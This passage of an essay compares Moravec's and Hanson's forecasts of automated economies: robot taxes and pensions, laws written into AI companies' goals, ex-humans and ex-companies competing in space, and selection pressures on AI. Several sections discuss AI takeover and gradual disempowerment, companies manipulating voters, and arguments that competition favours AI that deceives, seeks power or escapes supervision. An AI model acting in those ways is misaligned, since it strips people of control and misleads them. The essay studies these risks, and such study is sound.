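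People could still sell services to one another, and Moravec expected that almost everyone might eventually work at amusing other people. But he saw a flaw in this arrangement. A singer can live by singing for farm workers, who pay her from the wages they earn in the food industry, and she spends that money on food. If robots replace the farm workers, her money still goes to the food companies but doesn't come back to her, because robots do not buy concert tickets. Food becomes very cheap, but the singer's income falls too. In what he called the "ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with goods that no one could afford.

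Moravec knew that this picture leaves out the shareholders, who collect dividends without working and can go on buying songs. Adding them produces something like feudal society, with robots in place of serfs, capital in place of land, and most people living by serving the owners. He doubted that a majority with the vote and plenty of free time would tolerate this for long.

The shareholders matter more than he allowed, because they own the money that builds up in a company. The singer lacks a claim on what the robots produce, and she can earn one only if the owners want something that robots cannot supply. Hanson's growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* leaves open whether they will. If buyers keep paying for the company or prestige of being served by a human, so that about 5% of output still goes to human labour, wages rise with the whole economy even after machines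 take over everything else. If buyers do not care who serves them, wages fall as fast as the price of computers.

### Shares for everyone or a pension from birth

In the early 1980s James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, proposed giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Under his plan, most people would live on the income, and those who squandered their shares could work for others. Moravec reported the idea with approval and noted that the American public already owned most of the country's capital through pension funds.

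His own plan used Social Security, the US state pension, which passes money from workers to retired people, although the government had presented it as a savings fund. Moravec expected that there would soon be too few workers to support the large postwar generation, so the government would have to subsidize pensions from general taxes. Robot companies could pay a growing share of those taxes, and the government could gradually lower the pension age until it reached birth. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he suggested starting with the age groups that automation had shut out of work. He admitted to "free-market reflexes", but he saw no point in strong rewards for human effort when even the best people would be no match for the machines.

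Albus's trusts would give people shares that a government would have to confiscate, whereas pensions funded by Moravec's tax would depend on what each new legislature decides. Moravec's later reasoning nevertheless favours the tax. Dewdney's *We, robots?* (1999) reports that *Robot* predicts the end of capitalism within a century, because companies that waste resources on paying their owners will lose to companies that do not. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) similarly describes the book's companies as owned "only nominally" by people. Such competition would make the shares in Albus's trusts worthless. It would threaten a tax less, because every company under the same government would have to pay.

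Some economists have stayed closer to Albus. In Moravec's feudal comparison the robots were the serfs, but IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* argues that workers will become serfs unless they own part of the machines that replace them, through company shares, stock options or a cut of the profits.

### Oil states and Switzerland

Moravec thought people would enjoy a life without work. He believed evolution had prepared them well to be idle and rich, because hunter-gatherers in a good climate could pick berries or catch fish for an afternoon and eat for several days. His main modern examples were Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where foreign workers paid with oil money do the work he assigned to robots. Within a single generation, these countries spread their wealth among their citizens through free health care and education, undemanding government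 jobs and welfare. He also admired Switzerland, where prosperity had kept groups with different languages and religions at peace through bitter disagreements, and thought Western democracies might come to resemble "lazier Switzerlands".

Poor countries could benefit too, because a robot factory needs a site and raw materials but no trained population. Moravec told Blair that international rules should require a robot company to pay taxes to the people of any country where it settles. Later plans for sharing the gains have often been narrower. In *Robin Hanson Reviews Rise of the Robots*, Hanson remarked that Martin Ford, who proposed taxing the rich and guaranteeing a basic income, would pay that income only to Americans.

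*Position* (2026) uses the oil states as a warning. It argues for a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, and compares a future state that lives on AI revenue to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments earn most of their income from oil and so have little incentive to look after their people. The paper says that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Moravec was closer to the truth about material comfort.

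The Gulf comparison is much less reassuring about power. Citizens of Saudi Arabia and the Emirates do not elect their governments, and Kuwait's emir suspended its elected parliament in 2024. Rulers there have chosen to pay people whose labour they hardly need, but those people have no sure way to make the payments continue. Norway has both oil wealth and a secure democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegians still work. Most Swiss work too, as Moravec acknowledged. None of his examples is a country where people who do no work have governed themselves for long.

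### Laws built into the companies

Moravec wanted robots to be denied the vote, as foreign workers in the Gulf are. He saw no precedent or motive for letting machines vote, and having the vote would be one of the few advantages people had left. The main job of voters in the twenty-first century would be to protect their pensions.

Moravec started from existing law, under which a corporation can own property and make contracts but has no right to life. A court can dissolve it, and competitors can drive it out of business. These penalties would still work on a company with no human managers to imprison. If a company resisted, the government could hire other companies to use force against it.

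Moravec placed more trust in controlling what the companies want. Each company would have a powerful planning system to work out complicated actions, and much simpler programs to score how desirable each outcome was, like the "pain" and "pleasure" programs of his second-generation robots. Lawmakers would write the law into the scoring programs. He imagined something like Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, expanded to include perhaps all of corporate law, with human rights, antitrust rules and weights to settle conflicts between them. A company built this way would not want to cheat and would happily die to stay within the law. It might still interpret the law in unintended ways, so he expected a period of adjustment.

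Accidents or human malice could still produce a rogue company, so Moravec planned two further rules. "Police" clauses would oblige law-abiding companies to act together against an outlaw. For example, if a mining company began to seize its neighbours' land, its electricity supplier would cut it off, its customers would refuse its ore, and security firms would move in if that failed. Antitrust clauses would forbid collusion and make any company that grew too large split into competitors. The police clauses depend on the antitrust clauses, because companies can restrain an outlaw only if it is weaker than all of them together. Other clauses would limit the dangerous powers that companies could sell to people.

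Platt objected that the second set of rules existed only because robots would break the first, so the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and added that writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

The police clauses protect people better against one bad company than against a bad law. Competitors can stop a firm whose software fails, but if the law has a loophole, every company shares it, including those that would have to enforce the law. A bigger problem is that by 2026 Moravec had come to think that nobody could fully control a neural network by writing laws and loyalty into it. Without built-in laws, voters would have only fines, dissolution and whatever force they could hire, and the companies they hired would be no more law-abiding than the rest.

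### Two warnings of his own

Moravec expected ordinary goods to become too cheap to earn much profit. To pay their taxes, companies would have to keep inventing things people wanted, so they would study human psychology in ever greater detail. He warned that they would learn to manipulate people with subtle cues and nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He was writing about shopping, but the customers are also the voters who set the companies' taxes and laws. A company that could make people want its products could probably also make them want to lower its taxes, and the laws built into it would prevent this only if lawmakers had thought to forbid it.

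Moravec expected big cities and large countries to lose importance as people scattered into small communities, which he called tribes, each living on taxes from local companies. His second warning was that a tribe that got greedy and taxed too heavily would drive the companies away and lose its income, just as earlier tribes had starved after overusing their land. He thought this would teach people to expect less.

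The same pressure could push taxes far below what his plan required. Companies that need no skilled workers can move almost anywhere, and he had suggested that poor countries would attract them with lower taxes. If a thousand tribes compete for the same factories, each has a reason to undercut the others, even though all would be better off with a high common rate. International rules would solve the problem but would be hard to enforce in the world of small tribes he predicted. Heavy taxes on Earth would also encourage companies to move operations into space.

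### Hanson's human owners

Hanson also expected people to retire, but to live mainly on what they owned. In his 1994 essay, uploads multiply until wages fall close to the cost of running them. Total wealth still grows, because uploaded workers make land, factories and company shares more productive. Ordinary people can stop working and still get richer if most of them hold similar mixtures of assets, including shares in the firms that lend uploads the money for their new brains and bodies, and if a large part of the uploads' wages goes to repay those loans.

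His growth model, which gives a rough idea of the speed, assumes that the price of computers halves every two years. Under that assumption, the economy would double every 18 months once machines could replace human labour, compared with every 16 years before. For illustration, suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year in wages and $5,000 from investments when this begins. Two years later her wages are $25,000 and, if she has kept the same share of the world's capital, her investments bring in about $12,000, so she is poorer. After six years her wages are about $6,000, but her investments bring in about $74,000. A neighbour with the same job and no investments has only the $6,000.

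The woman has to reinvest as much of her return as other owners do, or her share will shrink. She also has to own something before the change begins. Hanson thought most people's wealth would still be their ability to work, which was about to lose its value. He therefore wanted financial markets that let people exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, and he criticized tax laws that encourage families to put nearly everything into a house.

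He expected many people to ignore this advice, fail to spread their risks, and then demand that politicians rescue them. He argued that governments should then tax uploads and copying, compensate the losers, and resist calls for a ban. A ban would only delay uploading until some other country allowed it. By then computers would be cheaper, so the first uploads would run faster and multiply sooner, making the change more sudden and less equal. A tax would slow growth somewhat, but total wealth would still grow faster than it would without uploads. He admitted that politicians are bad at identifying losers, and added in a footnote that, counting each copy as a person, poor uploads would be paying the tax to relatively rich humans.

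*The Age of Em* keeps Moravec's idea of humans as retired owners. According to a summary by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, emulations crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to people, "at least for a while". People quickly have to retire, but collectively they are rich and get richer fast. This doesn't mean that every person has a share of the wealth.

In a 2016 Econlib post, Bryan Caplan objected to Hanson's description of these people as marginalized. He argued that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalized if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets. Hanson answered that he was using his audiences' language, because many listeners disliked the idea that people would no longer be at the centre of events, even if they could own most of the emulations' world for a while. Caplan also complained on Econlib that the book hardly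 covers how these newly rich people would live, how many children they would have, or what would happen to their politics and religion. Moravec gave those questions more space in a single chapter.

### Willing servants or neighbours with rights

Moravec and Hanson disagreed sharply about how people should treat the workers who supported them. Moravec had few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage". Enslaving a human takes force, indoctrination and constant watchfulness because it goes against human motives, but engineers could build a robot to enjoy serving. He gave worker insects and self-sacrificing mothers as examples of creatures that already serve this way.

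Hanson's uploads have human motives, so they might well resent bondage. He wanted them to live and trade among ordinary people, because slaves and other sharply segregated classes have rebelled, while revolts are rare between groups that mix. Short people, in his example, are unlikely to revolt against tall people because they have tall friends and fear that the killing would spread to blond people next. He thought it might be unwise to banish uploads to space or the seas, tax them especially heavily, or treat them as property.

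Hanson's advice also covered AI, but Moravec would have replied that his robots could not want to revolt. The disagreement depends on whether engineers can reliably choose what a machine wants. If they can, Moravec's servants are safe, though some people would still think it wrong to make them. If they cannot, his plan creates a large, powerful class with no vote and no property, which is the situation Hanson thought most likely to end in violence. More recently, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have made a similar argument, that AIs with rights to hold property and make contracts would have more to lose from a conflict with people.

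Integrating robots into human society also has risks. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which robots join the workforce in 2030 as legal persons and promise to give their earnings to charity. They soon become the main producers and consumers, and humans become a minority of the electorate with little power even when they vote together. Moravec's ban on robot voting would prevent this. Hanson's open society might not, because voters who can copy themselves can outnumber everyone else. If uploads are barred from voting, they become a segregated class again, and human pensioners have to hope that friendship and trade will make up for it.

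### Would people who do not work keep their power?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that emulations will be reluctant to rob or kill ordinary humans if both rely on the same legal, financial and political systems and still have many direct social ties. Young workers today could vote to seize the savings of the old, but they hold back partly because they expect to be old themselves. In Hanson's forecast emulations also retire, by running at slower speeds, so they would have a similar reason not to want courts to get used to confiscating retirees' savings.

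The weakness of this argument is that courts can protect one group's property and not another's. Colonial governments took land from native peoples while strictly enforcing contracts between settlers, and the settlers' property did not become noticeably less safe. Emulations could write a law that protected their own retired workers but not biological humans.

Caplan used arithmetic to argue against the same hope. Emulations live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation of them had only a 0.5% chance of taking humanity's property, he calculated, the chance over a human year would be around 40%, which implies about 100 generations. The 0.5% is invented, and a chance of 0.01% per generation would give only about 1% a year. He also assumed that the risk starts afresh with each generation, though an institution that has lasted fifty generations may be safer than a new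 one. His more general point still holds, because a promise that people would expect to last a lifetime has to last through a very long history among the emulations. Hanson answered that he had offered only a hope, and that he could say little about what would happen after the era ended, which might be within a year or two.

Other economists have simply assumed the protection. *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), an economist's reply to Scott Alexander's fear of an economy that keeps running without people, argues that robots cannot copy themselves endlessly if humans own the iron ore. But ownership stops a robot only if someone enforces it, and in a fully automated economy the guards and police would also be machines.

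Jan Kulveit and his co-authors think people could lose control without being robbed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to hold elections and to listen to voters between them. If AI gradually replaces people in all these roles, that reason disappears, even without hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. Losing influence in one area also makes losing it in another more likely, as when companies spend the profits of automation on shaping politics and public opinion.

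In Moravec's plan, the companies pay the taxes and supply the force, and the people contribute only their votes. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how people could keep formal authority while actual power moves elsewhere. Each decision that bypasses them leaves them with less of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge the next one. Moravec's voters would have to understand the creative legal interpretations of companies far cleverer than themselves, and those companies would also be explaining the issues to them.

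One reply is that voters still have real power. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a new kind of corporation to make AI agents legally accountable, says that people will still elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute the money that AI companies earn. It also gives a reason to favour Moravec's tax. High taxes on wages discourage people from working because they can choose leisure instead, but an AI may have no clear sense of leisure, so a government might tax its earnings heavily and lose little output. That could allow a larger pension, but it does not explain why officials would go on obeying voters whom the state no longer needed.

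*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions without losing control, because they keep the means to change the rules. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence over the direction of civilization and have no realistic way to get it back. A rich and contented population could meet that definition. Moravec's pensioners would be safe as long as they could actually dissolve a company that refused to pay, but they could find out whether they still had that power only by trying to use it.

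*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions scenarios, including Kulveit's, in which AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose influence. Moravec's forecast of human retirement also describes a smooth transition. But people losing their jobs may strike, riot or vote for drastic laws while the state still depends on many of them. Such an interruption might slow the machines' development, or it might produce a harsher government that needs its citizens even less.

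*Position* recommends passing the tax before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. Moravec's method of lowering the pension age step by step has the advantage of starting early, while most voters still work. But the largest tax increases would come at the end, when voters would have the least bargaining power against companies that had the most to lose.

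## Ex-humans and ex-companies competing in space

Moravec expected some people to want more than a pension and to try to become as capable as the machines. His plan for governing robot companies did not cover them. Lawmakers could write the law into a company's software, but a person who had moved into a robot body would have similar powers and no built-in laws. He thought such people might trample the planet, by accident or on purpose. He also doubted that a ban would work, because people could change themselves in many subtle ways and some would do it secretly.

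### The price of going beyond human limits

Moravec proposed a compromise in "The Age of Robots". People on Earth could improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Those who wanted to go further would have to give up their legal status as humans, including the pension, the vote, corporate police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would receive enough money to set up a comfortable home in space, where they would be completely free. Earth would not help them or interfere with them again.

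Moravec thought voters might let a person both stay on Earth and leave. One copy, altered to prefer staying, would remain while a bolder copy emigrated. Under his theory of identity, both copies are the original person, so the same person would accept the bargain and refuse it. But if engineers can make a copy content to stay, they could offer the same change to anyone who wants to leave, and voters might prefer that to paying for departures.

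Robot companies would also have reasons to go to space. They would need huge research projects to keep inventing products, but would face high taxes on large, dangerous facilities on Earth. The sunlight and vacuum in space are deadly to people but suit electronics, so a company could land a small "seed" on an asteroid and let it build a laboratory from the local rock. The laboratory would send new designs home and receive news of how they sold. Dewdney, reviewing *Robot*, saw all of Moravec's regulations as ways to get superintelligences off the Earth.

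If the parent company failed, its laboratory would have no owner and would become an ex-company, Moravec's second kind of Ex. It would begin with Earth's corporate law in its software, but that law would rarely apply to the situations it met, and it would gradually rewrite itself without direction from human voters. An ex-human would be free of compulsory law from the start. Moravec expected the two kinds to become hard to tell apart as they traded designs.

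### Specialists, parasites and predators

The Exes would spread out and specialize. Some would defend territory near a planet, close to the Sun or among the comets, and others would leave for nearby stars. Some would die through miscalculation or by choice. They would trade inventions, skills and even whole personalities over a communications network. Parasites would also evolve, many from parts of larger beings that had begun to work for themselves. Moravec compared the scene to pond water under a microscope, except that some of the creatures would be as large as planets and much cleverer than people.

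He thought these beings would foresee the results of most fights and settle them in advance by surrender, compromise, joint venture or merger. Large Exes would absorb small ones, and some large ones would divide or found colonies. But space would develop faster than Earth because it had fewer rules and more competition, and an Ex that failed to keep up was "likely to be eaten". A neighbour would take its space, matter, energy and useful thoughts and reorganize them for its own purposes. Easton (1999), reviewing *Robot* in *The Reference Library*, describes predators that absorb anything unable to resist or elude them.

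Moravec thought this might be the usual fate of people who waited too long to leave Earth. A few might get past the dangers of the solar system, like turtle hatchlings that reach the sea despite hungry birds. Others might agree on terms with an established Ex before they left. The payment from Earth would therefore buy only a start, and it would be worth less the longer someone waited to claim it.

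By Moravec's theory of identity, an Ex could survive being absorbed. In a book extract printed with his interview with Blair, he describes a growing region of computation that absorbs early Exes in their starships and recreates them inside itself. They go on living without noticing, and they are safer than before because a powerful mind values them. But the region recreates only what interests it, so an Ex that fell behind because it had little to offer would be the least likely to be kept.

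### Reputation and constitutions

Moravec still expected most Exes to behave decently. They would change mainly by redesigning themselves, which allows bigger jumps than biological evolution does, as when radio engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors but kept a clever circuit design. But no Ex could foresee all the effects of a change in itself, and a prototype would reveal only short-term problems. So Exes would keep old rules of conduct that had worked for a long time, even if they could not calculate why.

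Moravec suggested that each Ex might divide its mind into a detailed design that it changed often and a "constitution" of general principles that it rarely changed. Ex-companies would probably keep much of corporate law in their constitutions. Ex-humans would keep ordinary human decency, since they would have no reason to make themselves psychopaths. Occasionally an Ex would alter its constitution slightly or copy part of another's. Exes with effective constitutions would multiply and those with bad ones would die out, so the constitutions would evolve by natural selection.

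His other reason was reputation. A person can keep up relationships with about 200 people, but an Ex could remember its dealings with billions of others, as a credit bureau does. Exes would live indefinitely, so a cheater could not wait for others to forget. Trustworthy Exes would find partners for trade and joint projects much more easily. The constitution makes this reputation useful, because past conduct would be a poor guide to a being that could replace its principles overnight.

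Reputation restrains an Ex only while it needs its neighbours. Suppose an Ex gains one unit of resources a year from trading with each of 50 neighbours, and absorbing one of them would bring it 20 units at once. If the others then refused to trade, it would lose 50 units a year, so it leaves them alone. Now suppose it has learned to make nearly everything for itself and gains only a hundredth of a unit a year from each neighbour. If it absorbed one, it would lose half a unit a year in trade. If its resources grow by 5% a year, the extra 20 units would bring in one unit a year, so it gains by attacking.

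The other Exes might not punish an attack in any case. A credit bureau records whether people pay their debts, not whether they are kind to weak neighbours. Moravec wrote as if eating an Ex that had fallen behind were an ordinary event in the ecology, so it might not harm the eater's reputation. Concern for reputation could make strong Exes deal honestly with one another without protecting weak ones.

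Constitutions would give the weak more protection, at least at first. An ex-company that kept the police and antitrust clauses from Earth would help restrain predators and never become one. But an Ex that dropped the antitrust clauses could keep growing while its law-abiding neighbours split themselves up. Moravec says that effective variations spread, and his mechanism does not ensure that they are decent.

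Deterrence may work better than either. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) assumes that no technologically mature civilization could profitably seize another's territory, because the defenders could turn their matter into energy and scatter it, leaving the attackers with a loss. A small Ex could make the same threat against a large one. The threat fails if the attacker moves too fast for the victim to carry it out, wants something other than resources, or offers terms that the victim prefers to destruction, such as life as a simulation.

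### Hanson's race between the stars

Robin Hanson also asked what selection would do to beings spreading through space, but he modelled their spread as a race instead of an ecology. In the unpublished paper *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he wanted to replace astronomers' guesses about alien societies with economic theory. Some astronomers had argued that only peaceful civilizations would last long enough to colonize the galaxy. Hanson thought the colonists at the edge of an expanding civilization would be whichever ones moved fastest, whatever the others valued.

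In his model, small ships called seeds land at "oases" such as stars. Each seed grows into a colony, which gathers resources and launches more seeds. Because nothing travels faster than light, nobody can enforce a claim to a star that nobody has reached, so whoever lands first gets it. Many seeds are lost on the way to dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns. The average number that survive to reach the next set of oases is

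(resources gathered − fixed cost of the launch site) ÷ (cost of one seed × number of seeds launched for each that survives).

A colony that stays longer gathers more resources and can launch more seeds, but its descendants move outward more slowly. Suppose that each flight covers 100 light years at half the speed of light, taking 200 years, and that one seed in ten survives. Patient colonists wait 400 years and launch 1,000 seeds, of which 100 survive. Hasty colonists wait 100 years and launch 20, of which two survive. The patient colonists advance 100 light years every 600 years, and the hasty ones every 300. After 30,000 years the hasty line has travelled 10,000 light years and the patient line only 5,000, although the patient colonists had many more descendants at every step.

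Colonists who hurried even more would overtake the hasty ones, as long as at least one seed from each colony survived on average. Any faster line dies out, so the race settles where an average of exactly one seed per colony survives. Hanson concluded that growth at the oases would balance the deaths in flight between them. These losses make tough seeds extremely valuable. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the rate of loss raises the odds to one in a million, and halving it again raises them to one in a thousand.

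Colonists who fall behind through bad luck inherit the preferences of ancestors who stayed at the front, so they try to catch up instead of stopping to build lasting civilizations. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling, leaves the thick trunks and misses an occasional sapling. This behavior could explain why astronomers see no aliens even if a wave of them once passed this way. Colonists in a hurry would ignore resources that take a long time to exploit, such as most of a star's light. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that the matter around each star intercepted less than 1% of its light.

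Hanson acknowledged that the silence is weak evidence for the model, since it would also be expected if civilizations capable of colonizing space hardly ever arise. But astronomers could also test the model. If it is right, they should find a wall of colonizing activity at some distance, few nearby resources of the kind that support fast growth, and perhaps some rubbish. He thought the model's most serious omission was a second, slower wave of colonists with different preferences, who might settle on what the first had left. A wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half as much space, so slower settlers could be common.

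Moravec had also described a frontier, but he thought it would become less important. In "Pigs in Cyberspace", a shrinking share of the machines' territory is undeveloped, and success depends increasingly on using settled matter in more refined ways. He told Blair that the robots at the edge would be like frontiersmen and the ones inside like white-collar workers, who would have to compete by being more interesting than their neighbours. Hanson's model covers only the frontiersmen, and in it they never trade or absorb one another, so reputation plays no part. Hanson said that a comment by Carl Feynman had inspired the paper, and he neither thanked nor cited Moravec. He had read Moravec's chapter on the Exes five years earlier, but the two accounts are alike only in that both men had a general faith in selection, and they describe different mechanisms.

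### How much of the commons would burn?

The wildfire is worst if colonization takes many short steps, because selection works over generations. Sandberg points out that an earlier model he worked on has far fewer generations. In that model, a civilization uses a small part of one solar system to send self-copying probes directly to every galaxy it can reach, and the probes then spread among the stars in each.

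A 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium described a race between two civilizations. The Eudaimonians turn star systems into homes for many people with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible. How much happiness can survive depends on the size of the Locusts' advantage. If launching seeds to other stars uses up nearly everything a colony has, the Eudaimonians must give up either the race or the happy lives. If launching takes only a small part of a star system's resources, they can launch first and use the rest to live well.

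In Sandberg's own model of a race, the group with more resources wins every destination when two groups start together and can see each other's plans. It can send the same probes to the same places at higher speed. Concentrating on a few targets doesn't help the poorer group, because the richer group can do the same. A Locust strategy therefore gives no advantage to a group that starts out poor. The result would change if the poorer group launched in secret, or if both groups had already reached the highest speed that probes can survive.

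Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete for scarce resources. His prediction for the frontier assumes that our descendants in space will also coordinate in small groups and compete on larger scales.

### Why fast minds stay close together

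In his summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects the speed of emulations to greatly discourage space travel. Their speed also limits how far apart they can live, because two emulations can meet in virtual reality as if they were in the same room only if signals pass between them faster than they can react. At a thousand times human speed, they would have to live within 15 kilometres of each other. A signal makes the 30-kilometre round trip in a ten-thousandth of a second, which feels to them like a tenth of a second.

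To the same emulation, an answer from the Moon would seem to take about 43 minutes, and one from Mars at its closest would seem to take four days. A seven-month flight to Mars would feel like almost six centuries, longer than Hanson expects a working mind to stay competitive.

An emulation could avoid the boredom by switching itself off for the journey. The main obstacle is that the money could probably earn more at home. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson thinks it might, money invested at home would grow 128-fold during a seven-month flight, and few projects on Mars could match that. Hanson's 1998 paper similarly concludes that colonists should not leave the solar system until growth at home begins to slow. The emulations' cities could therefore come first and the race to the stars later.

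Keith Henson, a space enthusiast whom Hanson had thanked in his 1994 essay, extended this reasoning in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, which considers minds running a million times faster than people. To keep delays in conversation to two subjective seconds, such minds must live within 300 metres of one another. Henson imagined them on the surface of a hollow sphere 300 metres across, deep in the ocean for cooling. At 100 minds per square metre, its surface of about 283,000 square metres would hold roughly 28 million. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson found most of this reasonable given Henson's assumptions, including that competition to seem sexy would push emulations to run as fast as they could.

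Moravec wrote in "Pigs in Cyberspace" (1992) that as thought speeds up, more subjective time passes while a message crosses a fixed distance, so places seem to move farther apart. Hanson made the same point in his 1994 essay. He probably knew Moravec's article, which *Extropy* had reprinted the year before, but anyone who thinks about signals and fast minds could reach the same conclusion. Moravec concluded from this effect that the machines' territory would seem to grow from the inside as it expanded outward, whereas Hanson concluded that emulations would stay at home.

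Hanson also differs from Moravec on where the new minds live. Moravec's superhuman minds leave Earth, which becomes what Taylor (1998), reviewing *Robot* for *Booklist*, calls a nature refuge. Hanson's emulated minds crowd into a few cities, partly because, as Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) notes, they have lower commuting costs. Both forecasts give ordinary people most of the Earth, but in Hanson's, the minds that could take it from them live there too.

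### Would selection favour selfish machines?

Moravec relied on selection to preserve good conduct among the Exes, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects selection to do the opposite. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that the most successful AI systems will probably have undesirable traits, because competition among companies and armies will favour systems that replace people, deceive and gain power. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) reasoned that because natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, future AI systems will tend to be selfish, by which he means that they favour themselves and their own kind.

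Competition can reduce human control over AI even if no designer is malicious. Suppose a firm lets its AI system act with less supervision and beats its more careful rivals. The rivals copy the system or lose business, and either way less supervised systems become more common. The same thing happens again with the next small loss of control.

Hendrycks and Moravec may both be right, because they describe behaviour towards different parties. Selection could favour machines that deal honestly with partners who have something to offer and ignore everyone else. In Moravec's solar system those partners are other Exes, and in Hendrycks's forecast people gradually lose the work that made them useful.

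In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that evolution does not always produce selfishness. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that processes of change can be more or less Darwinian, and argue that change directed by designers is less Darwinian than blind competition among living things. In *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs?*, a talk summary, Boudry compares AI development to dog breeding. Breeders chose friendly, obedient animals, and even highly competitive companies choose helpful AI systems because customers want them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees that current selection makes AI submissive. It argues that the real danger is flattery, since a system that always agrees with its users can make unhealthy beliefs more extreme.

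The comparison with dogs works as long as people do the breeding. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that people will control the reproduction of systems that design their own successors, at least at first, by deciding which ones get computers to run on. Boudry is similarly cautious in the title of a 2026 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, cited in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which calls AI that can evolve "not yet a Darwinian threat". Opponents of the article, listed in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), answered that the threat was too grave to leave to intuition. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry also disputes a non-evolutionary argument that almost any goal would give an intelligent machine a reason to seek power. He says this argument rests on contested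 assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

Moravec had already made a similar distinction between companies on Earth and ex-companies in space. His companies on Earth survive only by pleasing human customers, so they are domesticated in Boudry's sense. An ex-company has lost its customers, owner and lawmakers, so it is like a feral dog. Boudry's reasons for expecting tame machines on Earth are therefore also reasons to worry about Moravec's machines in space.

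*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines when selection would favour machines that help people. Helping makes it harder for a machine lineage to multiply, and mutual benefit alone does not make helping spread. In the paper's mathematical model, a lineage can still do best with a mixture of helpful and self-serving behaviour, because it has to survive bad times as well as good ones.

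A lineage that mixes self-serving and helpful copies can outgrow one made entirely of either kind, as an invented example shows. Suppose that self-serving copies triple in an ordinary year, but nine in ten of them perish in a disaster year. Helpful copies stay constant in number because people restore them after a disaster. If these years alternate, an entirely self-serving lineage falls to 30% of its size every two years, and an entirely helpful one stays the same. A lineage that makes half of each generation helpful doubles in the ordinary year and falls to 55% in the disaster year, so it grows by 10% every two years.

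In this example, people have to know which copies to restore, because helping every copy equally would give helpful lineages no advantage. Likewise, in the model, selection favours no helpful behaviour when support is not targeted accurately enough. Moravec's Exes cannot earn such support, because their bargain with Earth rules out further help from home. They would have to insure one another, and the strongest would need insurance least.

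### Exile or integration

In 1994 Hanson warned against banishing uploads to space because he thought that groups which mix seldom fight. He noted that neighbouring nations have gone to war, and that ethnic minorities have revolted against governments run by other ethnic groups. Moravec's bargain removes the everyday ties Hanson relied on. An Ex has no vote or pension on Earth and no right to return, so it would lose little by attacking.

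Moravec's exile is at least voluntary, whereas Hanson was warning against a ban. Someone who takes the payment and leaves has less reason for resentment than someone a government has expelled. But this is true only of the first generation of ex-humans. The copies and colonies they make in space never agreed to exile, and ex-companies end up there because someone else went bankrupt.

Moravec relied on distance and defence to protect Earth. He thought superintelligences could grow for a very long time before they had much effect on the galaxy, and that companies might extend their police rules into a planetary defence. But he expected the economy in space to grow faster than Earth's. For example, if it started at a hundredth the size of Earth's and grew 10% a year while Earth's grew 3%, it would catch up in about 70 years, and after that Earth's defenders would fall further behind every year.

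Other writers disagree about whether spreading into space makes people safer. In Nautilus, Phil Torres argued from evolutionary biology and international relations theory that colonizing space could make human annihilation more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls his picture of a war of all against all largely flawed and warns that such arguments could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Torres's worry applies more strongly to Moravec's plan than to ordinary colonization, because the plan sends only the most powerful and least accountable minds into space.

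None of the main later forecasts of many competing powers keeps Moravec's exile of ex-humans and ex-companies to space. Hanson's emulations live in cities on Earth, Hendrycks's AI systems work for companies and armies, and in *Gradual Disempowerment* AI takes over roles inside existing institutions. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's competing machine minds share an economy with the people who own capital. These forecasts keep the competition, but people no longer have a protected planet to themselves.

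Exile would also be hard to maintain in a world of many independent powers, because every government would have to enforce it. Any government that let its superhuman residents stay would gain their work and taxes, and its rivals would have to forgo the same gains or drop the ban too. A single world authority could enforce the ban, but the powers would then no longer be competing independently.

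## Uploaded minds that competition strips of human traits

Moravec doubted that uploaded people could both keep up with the machines and stay human. "Pigs in Cyberspace" describes a human mind that moves into a computer and can earn its living among artificial intelligences only by giving up its human traits, one after another. The title recalls "Pigs in Space", a sketch on *The Muppet Show*, because human minds would be as out of place in the machines' world. Bostrom later described a similar process with a worse ending, in which the minds that win feel nothing. Hanson, however, expected uploads to stay recognizably human for an era, because nobody would know how to redesign them.

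### Room for 10³⁰ cities

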